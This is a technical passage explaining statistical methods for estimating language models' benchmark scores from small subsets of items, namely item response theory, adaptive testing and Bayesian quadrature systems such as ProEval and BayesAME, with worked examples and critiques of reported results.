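When an item with a = 1.5 has a difficulty that matches the target's ability, p is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25 = 0.56. If the item is two units too easy, p is 0.95 and the information falls to 0.10. Twenty matched items give a standard error of about 0.30, and twenty easy ones about 0.70. It would take about 111 of the easy items to reach the same standard error as the 20 matched ones.

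An item's information depends on the square of its discrimination, a, so an item with a = 3 whose difficulty matches the model's ability gives as much information as four matched items with a = 1.5. But items with steep curves are informative only over a narrow range of abilities. When both items are two units too easy for the model, the steeper one gives 0.02 units of information and the flatter one gives 0.10. A fixed subset of steep items can therefore be excellent for models near one ability and nearly useless for the rest.

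### From ability back to a score

Ability is not the pool average, so an evaluator who wants the average has to convert. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, proposed an estimator called *performance-IRT* (p-IRT), which keeps the real scores on the items the target ran and fills in predicted chances of success for the others:

estimated score = (n/N) × (average score on the n items run) + (1 − n/N) × (average p over the N − n items not run)

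If the target passes 70 of 100 items and the curves predict 66 percent for the other 900, the estimate is 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 66 = 66.4 percent. Unlike AIPW, p-IRT does not correct its predictions. Fitting the ability makes the predictions match the target's weighted total, but their unweighted average can still differ from the target's.

A second estimator, gp-IRT, limits this risk by taking a weighted average of p-IRT and the score on the subset. Suppose the subset score has a standard error of 4.35 points and p-IRT is always 3 points too low. With weight λ on the subset score, the mean squared error is λ² × 4.35² + (1 − λ)² × 3². It is smallest at λ = 0.32, where the RMSE is 2.5 points, lower than for either estimate alone. With more items, the subset score becomes more precise and should get more weight. Nobody knows p-IRT's bias for a new target, so λ has to be chosen from p-IRT's errors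 on earlier models.

*tinyBenchmarks* clustered items with similar properties, kept one from each cluster, and weighted it by the cluster's size. The resulting 100-item versions of well-known benchmarks had an average error of about 2 points, compared with 3 to 4 for a typical random sample of that size. A 2025 successor, metabench, calibrated on more than 5,000 models and kept the items that were most informative about ability.

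Both approaches give every model the same items, and such subsets can give very inaccurate estimates. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated p-IRT scores from two metabench subsets of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. The average error was 5.0 points with 93 items and 11.5 points with 58, compared with 2.4 points for 100 random items. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, a 154-item metabench subset had an error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the random items.

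### Choosing each item from the answers so far

Since an item is most informative when it matches the target's ability, the natural next step is to choose items while the test is running. *Computerized adaptive testing* does this as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the target's ability, usually the average of the reference models.
2. Calculate the information of every unused item at the current ability estimate, and run the item with the most.
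3. Estimate the ability again from all answers so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

A success leads to harder items and a failure to easier ones, so strong and weak models both end up passing roughly half of their items. The raw success rate then no longer indicates a model's average over the whole pool. An evaluator who comes to distrust the curves can't use that rate instead, though they could with a random sample.

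In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used adaptive testing to follow language models during training. They calibrated 2PL curves for six benchmarks on 102 models, then tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six other models. Their comparison separates the effect of scoring by ability from the effect of choosing items adaptively. In the table, "rank distance" is the difference between a model's predicted rank and its rank on a different benchmark of the same capability. "Fluctuation" is how much the score jumps between successive versions, relative to the total improvement over training. Lower values are better for both measures.

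| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | 100 items | 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, share correct | 20.0 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 19.8 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement in rank distance comes from replacing the share correct with ability, and most of the reduction in fluctuation comes from adaptive selection. The 100-item *tinyBenchmarks* subsets had a good rank distance (9.8), but their fluctuation (30.5) was worse than that of random items. Neither rank distance nor fluctuation measures the error in the pool average, so these results do not show that adaptive testing estimates a benchmark score more accurately.

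Li and colleagues' system, ATLAS, allows that comparison. They calibrated 3PL curves for five benchmarks on 3,467 to 4,680 models from a public leaderboard, and held out about a tenth of the models for testing. ATLAS picks each item at random from the five most informative, to avoid using the same few items for every model. It gives each model at least 30 items and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate falls to a chosen limit. With the strictest limit, 0.1, ATLAS used an average of 41 items on HellaSwag and its ability estimates were off by 0.157, compared with 0.240 for 100 random items.

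The advantage is less clear after conversion to a score. The table gives the average error in points for three benchmarks, and both measured columns use p-IRT for the conversion. The last column gives the largest error to expect from a plain average of 100 random items, calculated from the standard error formula with a success rate of 50 percent.

| Benchmark (items in pool) | ATLAS (items run) | 100 random items, p-IRT | 100 random items, plain average |
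|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (627) | 2.3 (48) | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| HellaSwag (5,600) | 2.0 (41) | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| WinoGrande (1,045) | 4.8 (70) | 4.9 | 3.8 |

On TruthfulQA and HellaSwag, ATLAS is about as accurate with fewer than 50 items as a random sample of 100, and IRT scoring is clearly more accurate than the plain average. On WinoGrande, which tests commonsense reasoning about pronouns, the plain average of 100 items should be more accurate than either IRT estimate. Even 70 random items should give an error of no more than 4.6 points, so the calibration brought no gain there.

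### Adaptive tests for graded scores

Summaries and translations usually get a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) adapt the 1PL to such scores in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*. They keep the logistic curve as the expected score μ and assume that actual scores follow a bell curve around μ with variance k·μ(1 − μ). The constant k measures how noisy the scores are, and they estimate it for each combination of dataset and scoring method. An item's information is then approximately μ(1 − μ)/k. This is the 1PL formula with 1/k in place of a², so the same adaptive procedure works.

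Their aim is to rank models, which allows further savings. The test stops for models that already differ clearly and uses the remaining budget on close pairs, preferring whichever model is cheaper to run. In each trial they calibrated on 17 models and ranked four others, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model. They measured success by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Averaged over nine combinations of dataset and score, τ was 0.75 for the adaptive test and 0.62 for random items, or about 88 and 81 percent of pairs in the right order. A fixed subset of highly discriminating items reached 0.71 and beat the adaptive test on four of the nine combinations.

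When the adaptive test rated one model better with 95 percent confidence, it was right 99 percent of the time, partly because it called 51 percent of pairs tied, whereas full evaluation found only 26 percent tied. The test used about 2 percent of the items for each new model, but calibration took 68 complete runs, four for each of the 17 models. Balkır and colleagues estimate that the test saves as much work as calibration took only after about 70 evaluations. A public score matrix can supply the calibration data without new runs, but few exist for graded scores.

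### Why equal accuracy can mean unequal ability

Li and colleagues describe two models that both answer 83.3 percent of WinoGrande correctly but have abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The first did better on hard items and the second on easy ones. In the 2PL, hard items raise ability more only when they also discriminate better, as was the case for the WinoGrande items that the stronger model solved. If two models run the same items, the ability estimate depends on each model's scores only through the total Σ a_j·s_j, which weights each score s_j by the item's discrimination a_j. Difficulty affects which ability corresponds to a given total, but it has the same effect for both models. In the 1PL, all weights are equal, so two models with the same number of correct answers on the same items always get the same ability. The 3PL gives a correct answer on a very hard item less weight than the 2PL would,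 since it may have been a lucky guess.

For example, a test might have ten items of difficulty 0, five with a discrimination of 2 and five with 0.5. Model X solves four of the high-discrimination items and two of the others, so its total weighted by discrimination is 9. Model Y solves two of the high-discrimination items and four of the others, for a total of 6. Both models solve six items, but X's estimated ability is 0.57 and Y's is −0.05. At these abilities, their predicted average scores are 66 percent and 49 percent.

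This is a fault for someone who wants the pool average. If the ten items represent a large pool on which both models succeed 60 percent of the time, IRT predicts a difference of 17 points where there is none. Such errors may partly explain why p-IRT did poorly on WinoGrande. They also do not necessarily average out across models. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, plotted ability against average score for several thousand models on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. On high school government and politics, the points fell into separate curved bands, one of which consisted mainly of models derived from Mistral's. Converting ability to a score would give the models in such a family similar errors.

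The unequal weights can help predict how a model will do on other questions. Li and colleagues ranked models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.50 when models were ranked by accuracy and 0.74 when they were ranked by ability. Between MMLU's college and high school chemistry questions, the correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.90. Rankings from random halves of the same benchmark also agreed slightly more when they were based on ability.

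Part of the reason is that some benchmark items have wrong answer keys. Stronger models tend to fail these items, so their discrimination is low and an adaptive test rarely selects them. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in a random sample of 100 from MMLU, but only 0.01 in an adaptive one. Leaving out mislabelled questions gives a better estimate of a model's knowledge but a slightly worse estimate of its published benchmark score, which includes them.

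But a good item can also have low discrimination if it tests an unusual skill. Discrimination measures how closely success on an item tracks success on the rest of the pool, not how important the item is. In a pool of mostly history questions, a few sound mathematics questions could get little weight just because they test a different skill. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, regard average accuracy and IRT ability as two different theories of what capability is, and argue that evaluators should state which one they are using.

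*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive skills, reports ability as its main score for a more practical reason. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 gave empty or cut-off answers in 2.3 percent of attempts because of infrastructure problems. The highest setting scored below the next one down when these answers were counted as failures, but above it when they were treated as missing and ability was estimated from the rest. Dropping the missing answers from a plain average would have been too generous, because they occurred mostly on hard prompts. IRT avoids this by accounting for each prompt's difficulty. A customer who pays for an empty answer might still prefer to count it as a failure.

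### Do AI models fit the assumptions?

An IRT model with a single ability assumes that one number explains which questions an AI model answers correctly. This assumption fits some subjects better than others. Takayama and Shimizu tested it on MMLU by looking for the main patterns in how models' correct answers to different questions occur together. In high school psychology, the largest pattern accounted for 64 percent of the variation and was almost 13 times as large as the next. In abstract algebra, the largest accounted for 26 percent and was only 1.7 times as large as the next. In high school mathematics, 121 of 270 questions had a discrimination of zero, meaning that success on them was unrelated to the estimated ability.

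Using more abilities can improve the description but requires more data. *tinyBenchmarks* fitted up to 15 abilities from only 395 models. Li and colleagues checked its curves with a standard index of misfit and got values in the hundreds, when values above 0.1 count as poor. This looks more like the fitting failed than like an ordinary mismatch. Yet the method predicted average scores to within about 2 points, so accurate averages are weak evidence that the estimated abilities mean anything.

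The formula for the standard error also requires answers to be independent once ability is fixed. Li and colleagues tested this by measuring how the variation left unexplained by the curves correlated between each pair of items. The average correlation was between 0.002 and 0.011, and at most about 2 percent of pairs exceeded 0.2. They conclude that independence holds reasonably well. But small correlations add up over many pairs. If 50 items have an average correlation of 0.011, the variance of their combined error is 1 + 49 × 0.011 = 1.54 times its value under independence, and the true standard error is about 24 percent larger than reported.

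ATLAS's results suggest a similar problem. If its standard errors were really within its limit of 0.1, its ability estimates would differ from the full-pool values by about 0.08 on average. The difference was 0.064 on TruthfulQA but 0.155 on WinoGrande and 0.157 on HellaSwag. Some of the excess may come from models of very high or very low ability, because their tests can reach the maximum length before the standard error falls to the limit. Jo and Wilson give a more general reason for doubt, which is that a language model's errors often come from the phrasing of a question, the system prompt or the sampling settings, and a change in any of these can shift many answers in the same direction.

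Item parameters also have to be the same for the target as for the reference models. Li and colleagues tested this on ARC, a set of school science questions. When they excluded all 321 models of the Mixtral family from calibration and tested on them, the average error in the score rose from 3.2 to 4.4 points. Calibrating on models released before May 2024 and testing on later ones also gave an average score error of 4.4 points, and the error in ability rose from 0.084 to 0.126. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on OpenAI, Llama and Gemini models and then ranked three models from other families. The adaptive test averaged a τ of 0.76. The fixed subset averaged 0.63, ranking the models perfectly on five of the nine combinations but roughly in reverse on both TruthfulQA scores. Difficulty, which the adaptive test relied on, seems to have carried over better than discrimination, which was used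 to choose the fixed subset.

A model's estimated ability can change when the test procedure changes. Takayama and Shimizu compared 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards with the same questions. One leaderboard recorded the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the other recorded whether the model's chosen answer was right. Most models received higher ability estimates on the second. An evaluator who reuses calibrated items therefore has to use the same prompts and scoring rules.

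Wrong answer keys distort calibration, because a 2PL or 3PL model can only fit them with odd values of difficulty or discrimination. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, find such items by adding a fourth parameter, a ceiling on the chance of success. Using results from 114 models, they fit each item twice, once with a curve that rises to 100 percent for very able models and once with a curve that falls to zero. Of the 200 items where the falling curve had the largest advantage in fit, 95 percent were mislabelled. Running this check before calibration takes little extra work if the score matrix already exists.

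### How many reference models does calibration need?

Human exams often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen questions, but AI benchmarks often have the reverse. The number of models limits how precisely calibration can estimate each item's difficulty. Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and difficulty 0, and the reference models' abilities follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The same information formula, with models and items exchanging roles, gives the item's difficulty a standard error of about 0.16 with 100 models and about 0.46 with 12, which is nearly half the standard deviation of ability. These figures assume that the evaluator knows the models' abilities exactly, so real errors are larger. Running the target model on more items averages out some of this error but does not correct a systematic mistake in the curves.

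Zhou, Huang and colleagues, in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, nevertheless fitted a neural network version of IRT to 11 benchmarks with only 12 models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how reliable such calibrations are by simulating score matrices with properties taken from six real benchmarks. They compared four estimation methods, including a neural one, under 18,000 conditions. Classical methods could become too slow for large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models, or when the models' abilities did not follow a bell curve. Abilities often don't follow one in practice, because models cluster by generation and family. No minimum number of models can therefore guarantee a good calibration, because the distribution of their abilities also matters.

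Counting leaderboard entries also overstates the amount of data. Running one model at four temperatures, as Balkır and colleagues did, reduces the noise in its scores but does not supply four independent models. Slightly modified copies of one base model are not independent either. To exclude near-copies, Land and Bikel chose 114 models whose pass-fail results all had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

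Two groups have tried to get more information from each model's answer instead. Takayama and Shimizu calibrate on the probability that a model assigns to the correct option, which varies less than a pass-fail score with the same average. In their simulations, the error in item parameters fell with the square root of the number of models for both kinds of data, but it started lower with probabilities. When 100 models already had pass-fail scores, adding 50 with probabilities improved the calibration slightly more than adding another 100 with pass-fail scores. The size of this gain depends on how much noise the simulation added to the probabilities. But adding a few models with pass-fail scores to 100 with probabilities made the calibration worse at first, because the method gave the noisier scores equal weight.

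In *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate ability from the probabilities a model assigns to all the answer options. A model that narrowly prefers a plausible wrong answer probably knows more than one that prefers an absurd one. They used 189 models to fit a curve for every option of 31,554 questions. Including the choice among wrong options gave 101 percent more information than correctness alone, which would reduce the standard error of ability by about 29 percent for the same number of questions. The ranking from a subset of 41 questions correlated with the full ranking at a τ of 0.85.

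This is a strong result for the second stage, in which the evaluator estimates a target's ability, but it does not show that calibration needs fewer models. The 2PL has two parameters per item, while Fei and colleagues' method has ten for a question with six options, and calibration has to estimate all ten from the reference models' data.

Both methods also need multiple-choice questions and the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities, and for a model that reasons before answering, the probabilities before the reasoning are weak evidence of the final answer. An agent that fixes software has no list of options to choose from. For such tasks, an evaluator with few reference models can still reduce the number of parameters. Balkır and colleagues did this with their 17 models by estimating only a difficulty for each item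 and one noise level for the whole dataset.

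## How does Bayesian quadrature turn a few scores into an estimate of the average?

*Bayesian quadrature* (BQ) estimates the target model's average score without using the abilities and difficulties of item response theory. It starts with a guess about the model's score on every item in the pool and a table of how closely the scores on each pair of items are related. Each new result changes the guesses for all related items, and the average of the guesses is the estimate. The same calculation gives the remaining uncertainty in that average, so an evaluator can pick the item that would reduce it most.

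### Gaussian processes

A bell curve can describe beliefs about one unknown number. Its mean is the best guess, and its variance measures how far off that guess is likely to be. A *Gaussian process* describes beliefs about a whole function, here the target's score on each item. It assigns a mean m_i to every item i and a *covariance* k_ij to every pair of items i and j. The covariance is the correlation between the two scores multiplied by both standard deviations, so k_ii is the variance of the score on item i. If k_ij is positive, a better-than-expected score on item i raises the expected score on item j.

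A Gaussian process can cover infinitely many inputs, such as all the points on a line, but for a pool of N items it is just a list of N means and an N-by-N table of covariances. The starting values are called the *prior*, and the values updated using the results so far are called the *posterior*.

Suppose the target runs item i and scores s_i. The mean of every item j then changes to

m_j + k_ij/(k_ii + σ²) × (s_i − m_i)

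where σ² is the variance of any noise in a single score, such as a model passing an item on one run and failing it on the next. The last bracket is the surprise in the result, and the fraction determines how much of it carries over to item j. The covariance of any two items j and l also changes, to

k_jl − k_ij × k_il/(k_ii + σ²)

The evaluator repeats both steps after each new result, starting from the updated values.

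### The average, and which item to run next

An average of numbers that jointly follow a bell curve also follows a bell curve. The mean of the pool average, A, is the average of all the m_i, and its variance V is the sum of all N² entries in the covariance table divided by N². Write c_i for the covariance between item i and the pool average, which is the average of row i in the table. After item i has run, the two become

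new A = A + c_i/(k_ii + σ²) × (s_i − m_i)

new V = V − c_i²/(k_ii + σ²)

The usual rule is to next run the item with the largest c_i²/(k_ii + σ²), because running that item reduces the variance of the average most. The rule favours items that are related to many others and that earlier results do not already predict.

For example, suppose a pool has four items, each with a prior mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.2, and there is no noise. Items 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.8, as do items 3 and 4, and items from different pairs have a correlation of 0.2. The covariances are then 0.16 within a pair and 0.04 across pairs. Each row of the covariance table adds up to 0.44, so the variance of the average is 4 × 0.44/16 = 0.110.

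All four items are equally good to start with. If the target runs item 1, the variance falls by 0.11²/0.2 = 0.0605. The next choice makes a large difference:

| Items run | Variance of the average | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 33 |
| 1 | 0.0495 | 22 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.043 | 21 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.009 | 10 |

Item 2 adds little because item 1 already predicts it well. Item 3 is nearly new information, and it also predicts item 4.

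If the target passes item 1, its expected score rises from 0.6 to 0.92 on item 2 and to 0.68 on items 3 and 4, which puts the estimated average at 82 percent. If the target then fails item 3, the estimate drops to 51 percent. For any results on these two items, the estimate is 0.05 + 0.458s₁ + 0.458s₃. The ridge regression from subset scores to full scores also uses a weighted sum of scores plus an intercept, but it fits the weights directly to the reference models' averages, while BQ derives them from the covariance table.

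### Why the subset can be planned in advance

The target's scores appear in the formula for the new mean but not in the one for the new variance. Item 3 is therefore the better second choice whether the target passed or failed item 1. As long as the covariance table stays fixed, an evaluator can choose the whole subset before running anything, then run all the items in parallel. *Active Learning of Model Evidence Using Bayesian Quadrature*, by Osborne, Duvenaud and colleagues, calls active learning "pointless" in this situation and credits a 2000 report by T. P. Minka with showing that the best design can be found in advance. Adaptive tests based on item response theory, by contrast, give harder items after a success.

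BQ is older than AI benchmarks. "Quadrature" is a traditional word for calculating an area, and the method was meant for integrals that take a lot of computation. In 1988, Persi Diaconis described numerical analysis as a problem of Bayesian inference, and in 1991, Anthony O'Hagan developed a version of BQ. Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani later brought it to machine learning under the name Bayesian Monte Carlo.

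Osborne and colleagues used Bayesian quadrature to calculate how well a statistical model explains a set of data, including measurements of light from distant quasars. In their method, the choice of points again depends on the results. The method treats some parameters of the covariance as unknown, so each result can change the covariances, and it models the logarithm of the function, which makes the variance depend on the observed values. Even so, the calculated uncertainty was too small. For every method tested, intervals that should have contained the right answer half the time did so on at most three of seven artificial problems.

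In most of these uses, the inputs are numbers, and we can reasonably assume that nearby inputs give similar outputs. Benchmark questions have no obvious distance between them, so the covariance has to be based on something else.

### ProEval's two sources of covariance

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, April 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, offers two solutions. If reference models have already run on the same pool, ProEval sets each item's mean to the models' average score on it, and estimates the covariance between two items from how the models' scores on them vary together. Two items that the same models pass and fail get a high covariance, even if the items cover different topics.

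This version is closely related to the regressions described earlier. It is equivalent to using ridge regression on the items run to predict the target's score on each item. Each prediction is the reference models' average score on that item plus a weighted sum of their individual deviations from that average, and the regression chooses the weights. Unlike AIPW, ProEval does not use a random sample to correct these predictions.

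The other solution works even if nobody has run the benchmark before. An *embedding model* turns each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. The covariance of two questions falls as the distance between their lists grows. ProEval can use these lists as they are, or first adjust them with a small neural network trained on earlier models' scores.

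The software can also search for inputs on which a model fails, which is a different task from estimating an average.

With a fixed covariance, ProEval's choice of items for estimating the average does not depend on the target's answers, as Huang and colleagues note when they suggest choosing items in batches. Yet they criticise fixed subsets, such as those of *tinyBenchmarks*, for ignoring the target's behaviour. ProEval's reference models can still differ between targets, because by default it uses only those whose results on other benchmarks resemble the target's.

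### How accurate ProEval was

The main test used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target and ran it on 1 percent of each pool, or 7 to 20 items. The table gives the error in points. The random sampling figures are averages over five runs, while each BQ figure comes from a single run because the method always picks the same items.

| Benchmark (items run) | Random sampling | BQ, reference scores | BQ, raw embeddings | BQ, tuned embeddings |
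|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, safety of conversations (15) | 10.0 | 6.7 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| DIVE, safety of images (15) | 10.8 | 0.2 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| GQA, questions about images (20) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 17.7 | 7.9 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (13) | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments (15) | 5.3 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| MMLU, professional law (15) | 6.3 | 0.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| StrategyQA, multi-step yes/no questions (16) | 6.2 | 1.1 | 12.8 | 2.2 |
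| SVAMP, mathematics word problems (7) | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| ToxicChat, toxic messages to chatbots (15) | 6.4 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 9.9 |
| Average | 6.7 | 1.5 | 10.6 | 7.3 |

With reference scores, BQ beat random sampling on all nine benchmarks. It did nearly as well, with an average error of 1.9 points, when it could not use the target's results on other benchmarks to select reference models. BQ did worse than random sampling on seven benchmarks with raw embeddings and on five with tuned embeddings. Huang and colleagues, however, write that ProEval's variants consistently beat all the baselines.

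Oddly, raw embeddings did better with less information. When ProEval had no results from any model on the benchmark and started from a prior mean of 50 percent for every question, it beat random sampling on six of the nine. Chance probably explains much of differences like this, since each figure is a single estimation error for a single model. But there is also good reason to expect embeddings to be weak, because they mostly capture what a question is about, and two questions about the same point of law can differ greatly in difficulty.

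Adding the target's written reasoning to the embedding reduced the error from 12.8 to 7.1 points on StrategyQA but raised it from 8.0 to 10.4 on MMLU. It also requires running the target on every question in the pool to get that reasoning, so it saves money only if grading costs more than running the target.

The best-known result is that ProEval needs 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within one point of the true score. This result covers four of the nine benchmarks, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The version with reference scores often needed only one or two items. One or two pass-fail answers cannot determine an average to within a point, so nearly all of that accuracy must come from the prior, which was accurate because similar models had already scored about the same.

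The count is also the smallest number of items at which the error was within one point. An evaluator who doesn't know the true score can't tell when the error has become that small, and it may grow again afterwards. With 13 to 20 items, the error was above one point on three of those four benchmarks.

Results for the other 15 target models, which Huang and colleagues give in an appendix, allow a fairer estimate of the saving. Averaged over all 16 models and every benchmark they ran on, the error was:

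| Method, with 1 percent of the pool | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| Random items, plain average | 7.5 |
| Random items, BQ with reference scores | 5.0 |
| Chosen items, BQ with reference scores | 3.8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore one of the most favourable targets, but BQ still halved the error on average across targets. Halving it with random sampling would take about four times as many items. About two thirds of the improvement came from the reference models' scores and one third from choosing the items. BQ gave essentially no improvement for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemma 3 12B, the two targets least like the rest.

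### A covariance table from 15 models

ProEval had at most 15 reference models for each target. A pool of 1,500 items has 1.1 million pairs, and each pair's covariance must be estimated from those 15 models. Even if the models were independent, about one in 20 pairs of unrelated items would show a correlation stronger than 0.5 in either direction by chance. Some of these errors cancel in the average, which helps explain why BQ can estimate a pool average well while predicting single items poorly.

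A table of scores from 15 models contains only 14 independent patterns of variation. If the scores have little noise, the calculated variance of the average falls almost to zero after 14 well-chosen items, whether the pool has 100 items or 100,000. The formula assumes that the target's scores are a mix of patterns already present in the reference models' scores, so the calculated variance leaves out any error from other patterns in the target's scores.

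The problem is easiest to see with items on which all reference models agree. Suppose a pool of 1,000 items includes 300 that every reference model passes. Those 300 items have a prior mean of 1, a variance of zero and a covariance of zero with everything else. Running them would not reduce the variance of the estimate, so BQ gives them no priority. Even if the target runs one and fails it, the prediction for that item stays at 1. If the target fails 30 of the 300, the estimate will be three percentage points too high, assuming the other predictions are right, even after running the entire pool.

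Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, make a more general version of this objection. ProEval averages its predicted values for all items, including those the target has run, so the estimate is not guaranteed to approach the true pool average even when the subset is large. Using the real scores wherever they are available would fix this. When the target has run only 1 percent of the pool, that change would move the estimate by at most one percentage point, so the objection matters mainly for evaluators who run a large part of the pool.

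ProEval has only a weak mathematical guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimate is "unbiased and bounded". Unbiased means that, averaged over possible sets of reference models, the estimate equals the one you would get from the same results if you knew the correct means and covariances. Unlike a random-sample mean, the estimate is not guaranteed to be right on average for a given target.

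The bound limits how far the two estimates can differ. According to Huang and colleagues, it is informative only if the number of reference models grows faster than the number of items. They consider this realistic during development, when a team may save thousands of versions of a model. But the formula's divisor is the number of reference models minus the number of items run, minus two. With 15 reference models and 13 or more items, the divisor is zero or negative, so the bound does not exist for eight of the nine benchmarks in the main test.

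The formula needs far more reference models than items to give a useful bound. With 1,500 items, 15 of them run, a score variance of 0.25 and a 95 percent guarantee, the bound falls below 100 points only with about two million reference models. The case for ProEval therefore depends on its measured errors.

### Buckets of identical items in BayesAME

BayesAME, which Google DeepMind published in July 2026, also uses a Gaussian process and reference scores, but it builds the covariance differently. It first groups the items into *buckets*, so that each reference model gets the same score on every item in a bucket. If there are three reference models, all items that the first two pass and the third fails go into the same bucket. BayesAME then treats the target's ability on each bucket as unknown, with a prior mean equal to the reference models' average score there.

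The covariance between two buckets is

α × exp(−β × d)

where d is the average squared difference between the reference models' scores on the two buckets. With pass-fail scores, d is simply the share of reference models that pass one and fail the other. If α is 0.2 and β is 2, the covariance is 0.16 for buckets on which a tenth of the models differ and 0.07 for those on which half do.

This replaces a separate estimate for every pair of items with two parameters, α and β. BayesAME fits them to the target's own scores and updates them after every 50 items, so the results can influence which items are chosen later. A bucket that every reference model passes has the same prior variance α as any other, so the estimate can still change if the target fails items there.

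The actual score on an item varies around the ability for its bucket. BayesAME makes this variation larger in larger buckets, because many items with the same reference scores may still differ in ways that affect the target's scores. Like p-IRT, the basic estimate averages actual scores for the items run and predicted scores for the rest. It therefore equals the true average once the target has run on every item.

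BayesAME chooses the item with the largest *information gain*, which is half the natural logarithm of the variance of the average before running the item divided by the variance after. In the four-item example, once item 1 has been run, the gain is ½ × ln(0.0495/0.0092) = 0.84 for item 3 and 0.07 for item 2. The gain is always larger when the variance falls further, so this rule picks the same items as ProEval's given the same covariance table.

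Both rules optimize only the next choice, and the best single item may not belong to the best pair. To test whether this matters, Cordero Encinar and colleagues searched for the best two or five items at once. The results were about as accurate as when they chose one item at a time, which suggests that evaluators can run several items in parallel without losing much accuracy.

### When the buckets are too coarse

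Choosing items this way works poorly when buckets are large. Suppose 400 of 1,000 items are in one bucket and the target has run ten of them. The prediction for the other 390 makes up 39 percent of the estimate, so if it is off by five points, the estimate is off by about two. Cordero Encinar and colleagues found that even one large bucket could bias the estimate when nearly every other item had its own bucket.

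BayesAME therefore chooses items by information gain only if the number of buckets is within ten of the number of items. Otherwise it chooses items at random and uses the AIPW formula with predictions from the Gaussian process. A small bias remains because the method uses the same scores to make the predictions and to correct them.

The fallback is common with pass-fail scores. Ten reference models can produce at most 1,024 different score patterns, and far fewer occur in practice because models tend to fail the same items. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, BayesAME could not choose items with about nine reference models but could with about 46. On 1,890 business and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, even 78 were too few.

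Graded scores largely avoid the problem. If the score is the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, two items rarely have identical scores across all reference models. But the evaluator then estimates the average probability rather than the share of questions the model gets right.

To measure how much choosing items helps, Cordero Encinar and colleagues also ran BayesAME on random items, with target models drawn from the same group as the reference models. Their error measure covers all subset sizes and gives more weight to large ones. On the three pass-fail benchmarks where BayesAME could choose items, choosing them reduced the error by 7 to 13 percent compared with random items. On six benchmarks with graded scores, it reduced the error by 2 to 26 percent. They also tried adding question embeddings to the reference scores that describe each item, but found no real improvement.

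### Pass-fail scores do not follow a bell curve

Both systems describe scores that can only be 0 or 1 with a bell curve, which allows any value. One consequence is that predictions can be impossible. Suppose half the reference models pass item A, half pass item B, and the two are unrelated. A model passes item C only if it passes both A and B, so a quarter of the models pass C. A Gaussian process with covariances from these scores, and no noise, gives the following predictions:

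| Target's results on A and B | Predicted score on C | Correct score on C |
|---|---|---|
| Fails both | −0.25 | 0 |
| Passes one | 0.25 | 0 |
| Passes both | 0.75 | 1 |

The predictions are right on average, since half of all models pass exactly one of the two items. But the predicted score is too low for models that pass both or fail both, and too high for the rest. These errors can partly cancel in a large pool, but not if many items depend on combinations of skills in the same way, which is why Bowyer and colleagues' regression used the squared similarity.

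The estimate of uncertainty is also wrong. In the four-item example, the variance of item 2 after item 1 is run is 0.072, whether item 1 is a pass or a failure. A real pass-fail item would have a variance of 0.074 after a pass, when its chance of success is 92 percent, and 0.106 after a failure, when its chance is 12 percent. The results should therefore affect which item is most useful to run next. An evaluator can plan the subset in advance only because the method assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

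Statisticians have standard models for pass-fail data, which keep every prediction between 0 and 1. With these models, however, the exact formulas for the average and its variance no longer hold, and the approximations that replace them introduce errors. Huang and colleagues tried one such model with 1 percent of the pool. Its error was 16.5 points on StrategyQA, compared with 6.2 for random sampling, and 5.2 points on SVAMP, compared with 6.5 for random sampling. They say the model needs more investigation before anyone can draw firm conclusions. They also tried rounding the ordinary predictions to 0 or 1 before averaging, which raised the average error with reference scores from 1.5 to 2.9 points.

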